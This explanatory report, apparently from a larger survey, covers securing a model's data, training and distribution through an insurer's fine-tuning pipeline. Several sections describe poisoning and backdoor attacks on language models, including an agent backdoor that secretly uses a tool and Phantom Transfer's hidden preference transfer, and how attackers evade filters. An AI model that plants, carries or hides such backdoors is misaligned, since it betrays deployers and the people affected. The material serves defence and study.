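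More complicated behaviour seems to need far more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that made an AI agent secretly use a software tool. Across 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked at least 90% of the time, and success became common only from about 1,000. The insurer would be safe from that attack even with all 250 poisoned claims left in, but this offers little reassurance, because "pay any claim that contains this phrase" is much closer to switching language than to secretly using a tool.

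### A filter that did well

The best recent filtering results come from data that pairs images with text. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that an attacker can make each poisoned pair look plausible but still needs the pairs to push the model in the same direction, which should leave a pattern across the dataset.

TraceGuard finds each record's ten nearest neighbours by image and by text. It then checks whether records that are close by image are also close by text and vice versa, whether a phrase recurs across records, and whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit better with those of similar images. It combines these measurements into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each record in the top 10%. It looks for a group of records with unusually high counts and removes it. The defender doesn't need to know the attack or the amount of poison,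 or to train a model first.

Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned records and 5.4% of the clean ones. The filter with the next-highest recall removed 46.9% of the poisoned records and 23.0% of the clean ones. When models were trained on data filtered by TraceGuard, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 set-ups. For one attack, removing the same number of records at random left a success rate above 87%, compared with about 4% for TraceGuard, so the improvement did not come simply from having less data.

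Removing most of the poison may not stop an attack, which is the insurer's problem with the 25 leftover claims. In tests on a real model, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. In a follow-up experiment, Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned records that TraceGuard had found, and the attack succeeded 79% of the time. Removing the missed records too reduced this to 1.6%.

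In tests of another attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four poisoning rates below 5%. In a third attack, an attacker who knew the method and varied the wording cut TraceGuard's recall to about 13% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from under 2% to about 16%. TraceGuard also removed 5–10% of the records from unpoisoned datasets with a single source and 20% from those with several, so an insurer that combined its own claims with a supplier's could lose a lot of good data. Most of TraceGuard's measurements compare images with text, so the insurer could use it on captioned photographs of damage but not on written claims alone.

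### Filters that found almost nothing

Results on text are less encouraging. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoned data that also raises a model's score on a standard test, which gives developers a reason to use it. With 2–10% of the source data poisoned, the test score rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and attack route, and the backdoor worked on at least 82% of new inputs that contained the trigger. An insurer that chose extra training data by how much it improved accuracy would have picked these datasets.

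They then tried two filters on the poisoned records, allowing each to flag up to 5% of the clean ones. The perplexity filter found 2.8% of the poisoned records in a set of multiple-choice questions and none in the other two tasks. The poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. In a set of tweets, for example, the median perplexity was 59 for the poisoned tweets and 233 for the clean ones.

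The loss filter had the same problem in a more extreme form. Wu and colleagues calculated that it would score a random poisoned record higher than a random clean one between 0% and 2.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranking was almost exactly backwards because they measured the loss after the model had learned the poisoned records in training.

A detector that consistently ranks poisoned records as less suspicious than clean ones can be useful if its ranking is reversed, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that flagging the lowest scores might work. But the insurer would have to know whether the poison raises or lowers perplexity. Gibberish raises it, and these attacks lowered it. Flagging both the highest and lowest scores covers both cases, but it either doubles the false positives or halves the number of records the filter can take from each end. It would still miss poison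 that scores near the middle.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested a different kind of harm. Their poisoned records made the model more likely to repeat other people's training records, which for the insurer would mean claimants' private details. With 50 poisoned examples, an outsider could recover 8.8% of one model's training questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

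The filtering test used 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones, and compared three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge. Each detector was set to flag 2% of the records, close to the true share of poison, which a real defender would not know. A detector that learns what normal text looks like did best when applied only to the answers. It found 39% of the poisoned records, and 37% of the records it flagged were poisoned. It found none when applied to the questions. The judge found 4% of the poisoned records, and under 2% of the records it flagged were poisoned, which is no better than picking at random. The poisoned records were sensible questions and answers about mathematics, so they contained nothing improper for the judge to flag.

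### Phantom Transfer

In all the attacks described so far, a reader who knew enough could find evidence of the attack in a poisoned record. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced poisoned records that seem to contain no such evidence. Their filters failed even when given a description of how the attack worked and what it was for.

Researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom while briefly answering a large set of everyday prompts. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns related to the target, or that a judge model rated as even slightly favourable to it in any of three readings. The remaining answers were short, correct and dull, such as a temperature converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Other models fine-tuned on these answers still began to name the target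 when asked for their favourite leader, religion or country, while models trained on brief answers from a teacher not told to favour the target almost never did. The effect also occurred across model families, for example when Google's Gemma 3 was the teacher and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on its answers.

The researchers then tested ten defences on the datasets, along with a control that removed 10% of the records at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target in answer to 50 "favourite" questions after each one.

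| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency against ordinary data | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency against a clean version of the same dataset | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge looking for suspicious themes | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Judge told the target and the method | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
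| Another model paraphrases every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Clustering of embeddings | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE, a refined spectral method | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on samples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Most of the poisoned records are hard to distinguish from clean ones. The word-frequency filters and the judges flagged at most 6% of the poisoned records. The versions without inside knowledge flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean records, so a flag was little evidence that a record was poisoned. Among the examples that the fully informed judge removed from the Catholicism dataset, one recommended the film *Silence*, which is about Jesuit missionaries, and another described humans as "soulful". Removing such records made little difference because the preference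 did not depend on them.

The filters did work against other attacks. Draganov and colleagues ran the word-frequency filter and the judge on an older attack with an unusual trigger word, and both found all of the poison. An informed judge also found every poisoned record in two attacks that hid a code in innocent-looking answers.

Paraphrasing worked better than the rest. The researchers call its effect marginal, but on GPT-4.1 Mini it cut the attack by half or more for three of the four targets, while making it stronger for the fourth, the United Kingdom. On the larger GPT-4.1, it lowered the Reagan figure only from 80% to 60%. The classifier removed the Stalin preference completely, but it was trained on samples of the poison it had to detect, which no real defender would have.

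The researchers also made a version in which a mention of Reagan triggered the preference for Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 records were clean. This version also survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. The researchers conclude that defenders should audit the finished model in addition to any filtering.

Filtering may still be useful, because these results are limited in several ways. Every record in the datasets was poisoned, except in the trigger version and one set of experiments on dilution. The attack spread a general liking for something, and the researchers did not test whether it could teach a specific action such as approving a claim. Its strength was hard to predict. The same method gave 96% for Reagan and 12% for Catholicism in one model, and 6% and 38% in another. The attack also depended on prompts that left the teacher free to choose its words. With very open prompts,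 such as requests for a story, a fully poisoned set of 5,000 records produced the target in over 50% of answers, compared with under 20% for moderately open ones. The researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers could notice anything.

### A fixed number or a share of the data

In the dilution experiments, the effect depended on the share of poisoned records rather than their number, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned records and 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, and both are 40% poisoned. *SilentCall*'s results support the view that the number matters. Its backdoor failed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however small the clean part of the dataset was, and adding clean data did not protect against larger numbers of them.

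The two findings can both be right, because the attacks train the model to do different things. A backdoor with a rare trigger affects inputs that clean records hardly ever contain, so clean records do little to counteract it. Clarke and colleagues found that they can even help the attack. A general preference isn't limited to rare inputs. It probably comes from slight tendencies in wording across the whole dataset, and every clean record counteracts them. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

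The insurer needs different precautions against the two attacks. Collecting more clean claims would not protect it against 250 records with a trigger, and would make them harder to find by sampling. Filters are worth running against the trigger attack, despite their false positives, because they remove cruder attacks and force an attacker to work harder. Filters offer little protection against an attack like Phantom Transfer, but the attacker would need to supply a large part of the dataset, and 250 records out of 100,000 would probably have no effect.

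The insurer can control that through its choice of sources. The firm that types up its paper claims has little freedom over the wording, and the labels are one of two fixed decisions. The risk would be much greater if the insurer trained on short explanations that an outside model wrote for every decision. All 100,000 records would then contain free text from a single source, and no filter tested so far could reliably show whether that source had a preference that the text could pass on. The insurer could have its own staff write some of the explanations or divide the work between unrelated models. It could also record which source wrote each one so that it can remove a suspect source's work later.

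## How can a trained model be tied to its data and training process?

The insurer's fine-tuning job produces a file of weights. The insurer can sign that file, and it has already signed dataset D, the cleaned and labelled claims. The two signatures show that neither file has changed since signing, but they don't show that the weights came from D. If someone had secretly given the job another dataset, the weights would have a different digest, but nobody would notice because there is no earlier digest to compare it with.

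One way to check that a model came from D is to train again on D and compare the weights, but they usually differ even when everyone is honest. Training makes random choices, such as the order of the records, though the insurer can repeat those by recording the random seed. Rounding is harder to control. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among many small units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Changing even one digit of the weights produces a completely different digest. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) lists random processes, dependence on datasets and hardware-specific optimisations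 among the factors that make training harder to reproduce than an ordinary software build.

Even small pipeline steps are hard to repeat. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) tried to rerun 40 steps from public machine-learning pipelines, choosing ones that needed neither a GPU nor a network. They could not reproduce 32 of them from the files in the repositories, mostly because of missing files, missing packages or errors in the code. Another four gave different outputs when run twice on the same version.

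An auditor also cannot reliably work backwards from a model to its training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on tests that guess whether a given record was in the training data, and concludes that they can neither confirm nor refute that it was. The evidence therefore has to come from the training run itself. Work on this goes back to "proof-of-learning" in 2021, in which the trainer keeps evidence of how the weights changed during training. Akgül and colleagues object that a trainer can often manipulate these logs or pick the convenient parts. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud published tools for verifying a model's training data.

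### A signed record of the training run

A simpler approach is to have someone other than the trainer watch the run and sign a record of it. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a prototype platform that does this:

1. An engineer submits a dataset, a base model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The engineer cannot submit code.
2. A worker program copies these inputs into an isolated container and trains the model there.
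3. The platform notes the settings, the software environment and the computing resources used.
4. The worker computes a SHA-256 digest of every input and output and lists them in a signed "link" file. The format comes from in-toto, a framework for signing each step in the making of software. It separates materials (what went in) from products (what came out).
5. The worker writes and signs an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), a machine-readable list of the datasets, models, software and settings. The AI-BOM points to the link file and summarises known vulnerabilities in the container.
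6. The worker puts everything in storage that only the platform can write to.

A verifier can run four checks. The first validates the link file and the AI-BOM's format and signature. The second validates only the link file, including whether the recorded step followed the expected rules. The third compares a single file's digest with its entry in the link file, and the fourth does the same for everything in storage. To tie the insurer's weights to dataset D, an auditor would need to run the third check twice, once on the weights and once on the dataset. The link file holds the digest of the whole dataset file but not its Merkle root, so the insurer should sign both.

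The platform offers these checks through its own interface, but a compromised platform could falsely report that its records were intact. A cautious auditor would do the same calculations on a separate machine, using the platform's public key.

The records are only as trustworthy as that platform. The prototype signs them all with one key, so anyone who stole the key or altered the worker could sign a record of a training run that never took place. It bans custom code because code running in the worker could also falsify the record. The ban is a severe restriction. The prototype handles only classification and regression on tables and images, using the TensorFlow library, so the insurer could copy the design but could not fine-tune its language model on it. If the insurer's own administrators ran the copy, they would control the key. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government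 consumer-protection agency might back such a platform. The insurer could at least assign its copy to a team that does no training.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification from OpenSSF, grades how far to trust a record of this kind. At build level 1, a record exists but may be easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service also prevents runs from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the steps that users define. AIBoMGen's design comes closest to level 3, as long as nothing escapes from the container. An engineer who typed the digests into a document after training would reach level 1 at best.

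Making the AI-BOM took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Large models take longer to hash, but hashing is still a small part of a training run. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would go undetected. The record would still identify the dataset, which at least helps the insurer find every model trained on it.

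### Training inside attested hardware

On a rented server, the provider's administrators can normally read and change whatever is in memory, including the program that writes the training record. A trusted execution environment is a part of the machine that the processor isolates from those administrators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a recent version that covers both the main processor and the GPU. The hardware encrypts the memory with keys the host never has, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. A customer can check that measurement remotely before sending any data.

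*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used such hardware, an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100 GPU, to attest training. The processor measures and starts a virtual machine containing the training software. The virtual machine obtains an attestation from the GPU, hashes the base model, settings and data as it reads them, trains, and hashes the new weights. The processor then signs a statement containing all of these measurements and a challenge from whoever requested it, so nobody can pass off an old statement as new.

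For the insurer, the signed statement would mean that this software produced these weights from this base model and these claims. As with the cleaning scripts, someone still has to read the software, because the hardware would sign the same kind of statement for a malicious program.

Large datasets need extra care because they stay on a disk that the host controls. The host could show the real records to the program that hashes them and different ones to the program that trains on them. PAL\*M prevents this by hashing each record at the moment training reads it. Like Gan and Ghodsi's lattice hash, its running total does not depend on the order of reading, but each record also carries its position in the dataset:

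total = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n), modulo a 2,048-bit prime

Here dᵢ is record i and h is a hash function. If training requires record 5 and the host supplies record 9, the total changes. Without the positions, the host could supply the right records in any order it chose, which can bias a model.

The measurements added little time to training. Fine-tuning models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 records took at most 0.2% longer when the dataset fitted in protected memory, and at most 2.3% longer when it stayed on disk. Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) took 5.9% longer from disk. Preparing the data took 60% longer from disk, because cleaning a record takes so little time compared with hashing it, but only 0.4% longer in memory. The insurer's claims are small enough to fit in memory.

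These percentages exclude the overhead of the protected hardware itself, because the comparison runs also used it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that confidential computing can add substantial overhead to data-intensive training, since the machine must encrypt all data going in and out. To measure this, the insurer would need to time a short run with the protection on and off. It would also need a recent GPU because, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), the most widely available environments protect only the main processor, where training a large model is often impractical.

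Chantasantitam and colleagues' guarantee assumes that Intel's and Nvidia's hardware can be trusted. It doesn't cover physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. They tested on a single GPU and leave proofs of training spread over many machines to future work.

A customer whose provider trains on ordinary GPUs has a less demanding option. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the provider trains at full speed and sends the customer digests of intermediate results. The digests divide the run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. Afterwards, the customer picks some blocks at random, and a protected processor recalculates them. The recalculated numbers have to match only within a small tolerance, which avoids the rounding problem.

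The chance that a random audit catches tampering depends on the share of blocks affected. If the provider tampered with 1% of the blocks, an audit of 300 random blocks would include at least one tampered block about 95% of the time. If it tampered with only one block out of 10,000, the same audit would find it 3% of the time. Sampling is therefore good at catching a provider that skipped half the training to save money, but much weaker against a brief, deliberate change.

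### Proving the calculation without special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. Someone verifying the insurer's model would not need to see the claims or trust the server. Akgül and colleagues apply this to LoRA's small set of additional weights, because proving an update of every weight would take far more computation.

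The trainer first publishes digests of the base model, the training settings and the dataset (a Merkle root). For each training step, it then proves that the batch of records came from that dataset, that the gradients follow from the batch, and that the weights changed as the settings require. Each proof includes digests of the weights before and after the step, so nobody can remove or insert a step. The trainer folds thousands of these proofs into one of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in a fifth of a second. In a test, changing the learning rate partway through a run made the proof fail.

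The mathematics works on whole numbers, so the trainer has to round decimals to a fixed number of places and approximate some functions. This changes the model slightly, and its perplexity on held-out text was 2% to 3% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Producing the proof is the slow part. Proving one training step took 16.8 seconds with a small LoRA adapter and 31.2 seconds with one twice the size, on a server with up to four large GPUs. With batches of 64, one pass through the insurer's 100,000 claims is 1,563 steps, or about seven hours of proving with the smaller adapter. This estimate may not apply to the model that the insurer chose, because the paper doesn't identify the base model or give its size.

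*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does give sizes, and its figures are much less encouraging. For a model of 3 billion parameters, one training step on a single record took 122 seconds to prove, plus 156 seconds to compute the cryptographic commitments on which the proof depends. At that rate, 100,000 records would take about 320 days on one GPU. Larger batches might reduce the time per record, but until someone measures a complete run on a named model, it is safer to plan for 320 days than for seven hours.

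| Approach | What the verifier has to trust | Models tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record (Vandendriessche and colleagues) | The training platform and its signing key | TensorFlow classification and regression models | About 0.4 seconds per run |
| Attested hardware (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | The chip makers and whoever reviewed the training software | 124 million parameters (training); 3.8 to 8 billion (fine-tuning) | Up to 5.9% for training and 2.3% for fine-tuning, plus the cost of the protected hardware |
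| Zero-knowledge proof (Akgül and colleagues) | The proof system and its software | Not stated | 17 to 31 seconds per step; 0.2 seconds to verify |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Liao and colleagues) | The proof system and its software | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 278 to 803 seconds for a step on one record; under 4 seconds to verify |

Attested hardware looks like the best value for the insurer if its provider offers it, and a signed record from a separate team is a reasonable minimum. A zero-knowledge proof better suits a developer that must convince outsiders without showing them its data. None of the three methods would have detected the poisoned web text in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

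### When does old evidence expire?

All of this evidence describes one version of the pipeline. Repeating every check after every change is expensive, so teams reuse earlier results, and a result can remain correctly signed long after it has stopped being relevant. Under the rules that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla set out, a release can reuse the result of a check only if all of these conditions hold:

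- Someone authorised to perform that check signed the result.
- The definition of the check has not changed since.
- The intended use and deployment setting are the same.
- Everything that the check is declared to depend on has the same digest in the new release as it had in the old result.
- The result is younger than the maximum age for that check.
- The result was a pass.

The age limit matters even if no file changes, because a March scan of the training container cannot include a vulnerability discovered in June.

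A release gate enforces the conditions. This program reads the list of mandatory checks from the current policy and blocks the release unless every check has a valid result. It does not use the output of the planner, the separate program that decides which checks to rerun, so a faulty planner can cause extra work or a blocked release but cannot get a release through without the required evidence.

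Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested the gate against nine faults and manipulations, such as presenting a result for an old dataset, editing a failed result into a pass, and letting the model team certify its own work. The gate blocked eight of them. A gate that checked only for signed passes under the current policy blocked three, and one that trusted the planner blocked one. All three gates let through the ninth case, in which a fairness test's definition of the groups being compared had changed, but nobody had declared that definition as a dependency.

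To find out how common such omissions are, they replayed 38,083 saved changes from 714 public pipelines that use Data Version Control (DVC), which reruns a step only when one of its declared inputs, its settings or its definition changes. This rule avoided 83.4% of step executions. But after 3.3% of the changes, DVC reused at least one result whose code or configuration had changed, and this happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines. The researchers examined 40 of these cases by hand. The missing dependency was real in 36, and in 14 the change had plausibly altered the result. That suggests about 1.2% of all changes left a result that was probably wrong.

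Release decisions rely on evaluation results, and evaluation steps were the most exposed, with 4.9% of reused results out of date. In a pipeline that Cook County, Illinois, uses to value homes, a programmer corrected one line of the evaluation script. The line had capped estimated values at 1 when it should have made 1 the minimum. DVC would have kept using the old evaluation because the script was not a declared dependency. The replay found out-of-date results after 83 of the 264 changes made before the maintainers declared their scripts, and after none of the 141 made afterward.

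Automatically declaring all the local code that each step imports cut the share of changes with an out-of-date result from 3.3% to 0.4%, while the share of steps executed rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. Software versions need to be declared too. When changes to them are counted, the original rule left something out of date after 13.2% of changes. Declaring both imported code and software versions reduced this to 0.4%, with 26.2% of steps executed. Rerunning a random 10% of the reused steps and declaring whatever turned up was much less effective, removing at most 22% of the problem.

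Public repositories include many student projects, so a company's rates may be better or worse. The gate also relies on authorised signers to report honestly, so it does not stop an insider from signing a false report.

### The insurer adds 2,000 records

Suppose the insurer receives 2,000 more typed-up claims from its supplier. At the same time, an engineer changes the script that removes names and duplicates so that it also catches duplicates whose dates are written differently. The insurer now has 102,000 raw claims and plans to fine-tune the base model again from the start.

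| Evidence | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's signature on the earlier delivery | Keep | Those records have not changed |
| Origin of the new claims | Verify the supplier's signature; compare a sample with the paper originals | Nobody has checked them yet |
| Review of the cleaning script | Repeat, including any code it imports | The script has changed |
| Cleaned dataset and its root | Rebuild from all the raw claims | The new rule may remove old records too |
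| Hand corrections and labels | Keep where the cleaned record has the same digest; redo the rest | Staff approved one version of each record |
| Poisoning filters | Rerun on the whole dataset | Many of them score records against one another |
| Signature on the base model | Keep, but hash the file again before training | The file should be the same one |
| Training record or attestation | Produce a new one | It is a new run |
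| Tests of the fine-tuned model, alone and behind the guardrail | Rerun all of them | The weights are new |
| Approvals of the chat template, system prompt and guardrail settings | Keep if the digests match and the approvals are in date | They do not depend on the claims |

A sample of 500 covers a much larger share of the 2,000 new claims than it did of the supplier's first 20,000 records. If someone altered ten of the new claims, staff would have about a 94% chance of including at least one of them in the sample. Running the poisoning filters on the new claims alone would save work but could miss an attack, because the effect of clean examples that Clarke and colleagues found means that even an honest delivery could activate poisoning already in the old data.

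To save time, the insurer might train last month's fine-tuned model further on the new claims. The old training record would then have to stay in the chain, because the weights would still reflect the old dataset, including any duplicates that the new script would have removed.

The easiest dependency to miss is in the accuracy test. The test claims pass through the same cleaning script before they reach the model, so the result depends on both the script and the weights. This time the new weights force a rerun anyway. But if an engineer later changes only the script that cleans incoming claims, the weights will keep the same digest, and a gate that doesn't check the script will accept the old accuracy score.

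## How is a downloaded model verified as the one its maker released?

The insurer's training records start with the digest of the base model. If someone had swapped the model before it arrived, the insurer would have recorded the digest of the wrong model. To rule that out, it needs evidence from the model's maker. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for such evidence, which works for models of any size and file type.

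### From a folder of files to a signature

To sign a model with OMS, its maker takes these steps:

1. List every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the chat template, and hash each one.
2. Write the file names and digests into a manifest with a fixed layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. Sign the manifest with a private key.
4. If using Sigstore, a public signing service, record the signature and the signer's certificate in its transparency log, which anyone can read.
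5. Put the manifest, the signature and whatever a recipient needs to check them into one small file, and publish it with the model.

The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. One signature covers all the model's files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if each file had its own signature, users could mix signed files that were never meant to go together. For example, an attacker could pair the newest weights with an old, faulty chat template, and both files would pass verification.

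The maker can sign the model with an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore's "keyless" method. In the keyless method, the signer logs in to an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, though someone who took over the account could still sign in its name. Customers can verify the model years later because the log entry shows that it was signed while the certificate was valid.

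The log also helps the maker detect when a rogue insider releases a model as if the company had signed it. The log makes the signature public, but someone at the company has to watch for entries in the company's name. Sigstore argues that the log prevents such releases, which slightly overstates its effect because it doesn't block them. If a maker signs with an ordinary key instead, the signature file contains no log entry, and the maker needs another way to notice misuse of the key.

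### Whose signature is it?

To verify the base model, the insurer gives the checking software the model's folder, the signature file and the expected signer's identity. For a Sigstore signature, the insurer also names the login provider that should have confirmed that identity. CoSAI recommends checking the identity against a written deployment policy before checking the files. This order also saves time, because a model that fails the quick identity check doesn't need to be hashed, which takes minutes for a large model.

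The software then checks the signature on the manifest, looks for proof of the log entry if there should be one, and compares every file with its digest. In Red Hat's demonstration, a small IBM model passed these checks. After Red Hat deleted one settings file, verification failed even though the weights were intact. Extra files matter too, because the serving software might load them. Under IBM's own instructions, the checker skips a folder and a settings file that belong to the version-control software rather than to the model. This is reasonable, but it leaves those items unverified.

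A valid signature shows that a model came from its maker only if the maker signed it. An attacker who alters the base model and signs it from their own account can produce matching digests, a valid signature and a genuine log entry. If the insurer copied the expected signer's identity from the attacker's download page, the verification software would accept the altered model.

The insurer therefore has to get the identity from a source the attacker is unlikely to control, such as the maker's website, a contract or an earlier release. It should keep the identity in its deployment policy, where no single engineer can change it. The policy should also name the login provider, because two providers may confirm the same address for different people.

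NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers to download NVIDIA's certificate from the web service behind the company's model catalogue. This weakens the check, because an attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and a first-time customer would see nothing wrong. A customer who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change. NVIDIA also advises checking the digest of the verification software, because an altered copy could approve any model.

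A valid signature may come from a model's distributor rather than its maker. For example, NVIDIA's catalogue marks a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 as signed. NVIDIA signs what it publishes, so the signature shows that the copy came from NVIDIA, and the customer relies on NVIDIA for the claim that it matches what Meta released. The same problem arises with models that many volunteers convert into smaller or more convenient formats. Conversion changes the files, so the maker's signature no longer matches, and a customer can at best get the converter's signature. No signature, including the maker's, shows that the files are harmless.

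### Most models probably have no signature

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, and CoSAI calls the catalogue the first major hub to sign models at scale. IBM signs its Granite models. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reported in 2025 that Google was at the prototype stage. NVIDIA, IBM and Google all contributed to the standard, so their use of it is weak evidence of wider adoption.

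No one seems to have published a count of signed models across the public hubs. Hugging Face alone has more than three million public model repositories, and in 2025 Red Hat still listed integration with such hubs as a future hope. CoSAI wants hubs to check signatures when a model arrives and to reject packages that have invalid signatures or contain files the manifest doesn't list. That would catch some problems early, but customers would still need to check models themselves in case the hub was compromised.

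The insurer's base model may therefore have no signature. In that case, the insurer can check its copy against any digests the maker has published elsewhere, perhaps in release notes, or against the same version downloaded from a second hub. If the two copies match, tampering at one hub is unlikely, but both would still contain any change made before the maker uploaded the model to either hub.

Once satisfied, the insurer can sign the files itself. Later checks against that signature can show whether the files have changed since signing, but not whether anyone tampered with them before the download. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the first, a signature ties files to a signer. At the second, signatures link each model to the ones it came from, as the insurer's signed training record does. The third adds signed details about development that software can compare with company policy.

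### Seven minutes for 140 gigabytes

Checking a digest requires reading the whole file, so larger models take longer to verify. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, timed a small program that checks a saved model before loading it. Verification took 0.032 seconds for a 10 MiB file, 0.326 seconds for 100 MiB and 3.334 seconds for 1 GiB, a rate of 307 to 312 MiB per second.

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, and hashing it at 310 MiB per second would take about seven minutes. This estimate extrapolates far beyond Dhekne's tests, which stopped at 1 GiB and used files that the computer had recently read and could keep in memory. Reading 140 gigabytes from a slow disk or over a network could take much longer.

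Hashing could also be quicker, because the manifest has a separate digest for each file, so a computer can hash several files at once. Red Hat notes that Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into pieces of about 20 gigabytes. Seven such pieces would take about a minute to hash in parallel if the storage could supply over 2 gigabytes per second.

Two research groups want to move the hashing to the GPU. In Sentry, Gan and Ghodsi load the weights into GPU memory, split them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hash thousands of blocks at once and combine the digests in a Merkle tree. The largest model they tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and took up 8.6 gigabytes. Hashing it on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At 26 seconds, the rate is close to Modelstamp's.

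The GPU was up to 269 times faster for SHA3, a newer hash function that ordinary processors handle slowly. For SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions to speed up, the same GPU was between 1.1 and 30 times faster. A data-centre GPU was up to 52 times faster on GPT2-XL. The simplest method copied the whole model first, which doubled the memory needed, while the best one needed only 54 megabytes extra. Gan and Ghodsi did not test a model too large for one GPU, and a 140-gigabyte model would be too large for most GPUs.

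The insurer also couldn't compare Sentry's result with a maker's list of file digests, because the root of a Merkle tree over small blocks differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file. It would have to check the files once the slower, ordinary way, then compute and sign a Sentry digest for later use. Sentry hashes the weights in GPU memory, so the chat template and settings need a separate check, which is quick because they are tiny.

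Spoczynski and Melara, at Intel, proposed a similar design in October 2025. They say it cuts the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but publish no timings. Some of their other figures are hard to reconcile. They say an ordinary processor needs several minutes for 100 gigabytes, yet they estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which works out at 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. They also promise less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which could hold only for data already on the GPU. Moving a gigabyte there from main memory takes about 31 milliseconds at the 32 gigabytes per second they give for the connection.

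Based on Sentry's measurements, GPU hashing looks worthwhile for companies that load models all day. The insurer might restart its servers once a week, so a few minutes of ordinary hashing would be a minor delay.

### Pinning the version and keeping a copy

As with its dataset, the insurer should pin the model by requesting one exact version, so that its servers never load a change it hasn't tested. Hugging Face stores each repository's history in Git, a version-control system that gives every saved state a commit identifier, a long string computed from the contents and history.

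| What the insurer asks for | What it gets |
|---|---|
| The model's name | The latest version |
| The name and a label such as "v1.2" | Whichever version the publisher currently attaches to that label |
| The name and a commit identifier | One fixed version, provided the hub sends the right files |
| The name, a commit identifier and its own list of SHA-256 digests | One fixed version, which the insurer can confirm on arrival |

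The check in the last row also protects against an attacker who replaces the current version with an old one. An old version's signature stays valid after the maker releases a fix, so an attacker who controls a hub could serve the faulty version and its signature would verify. Dhekne demonstrated this kind of replay with Modelstamp, which accepted an older model together with its older signed manifest. If the insurer has pinned the digests of the current version, the old files won't match.

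Pinning also stops fixes from arriving automatically. Someone at the insurer has to follow the maker's announcements and decide when to move the pin, and each newly pinned version needs the full set of checks, as a new model would.

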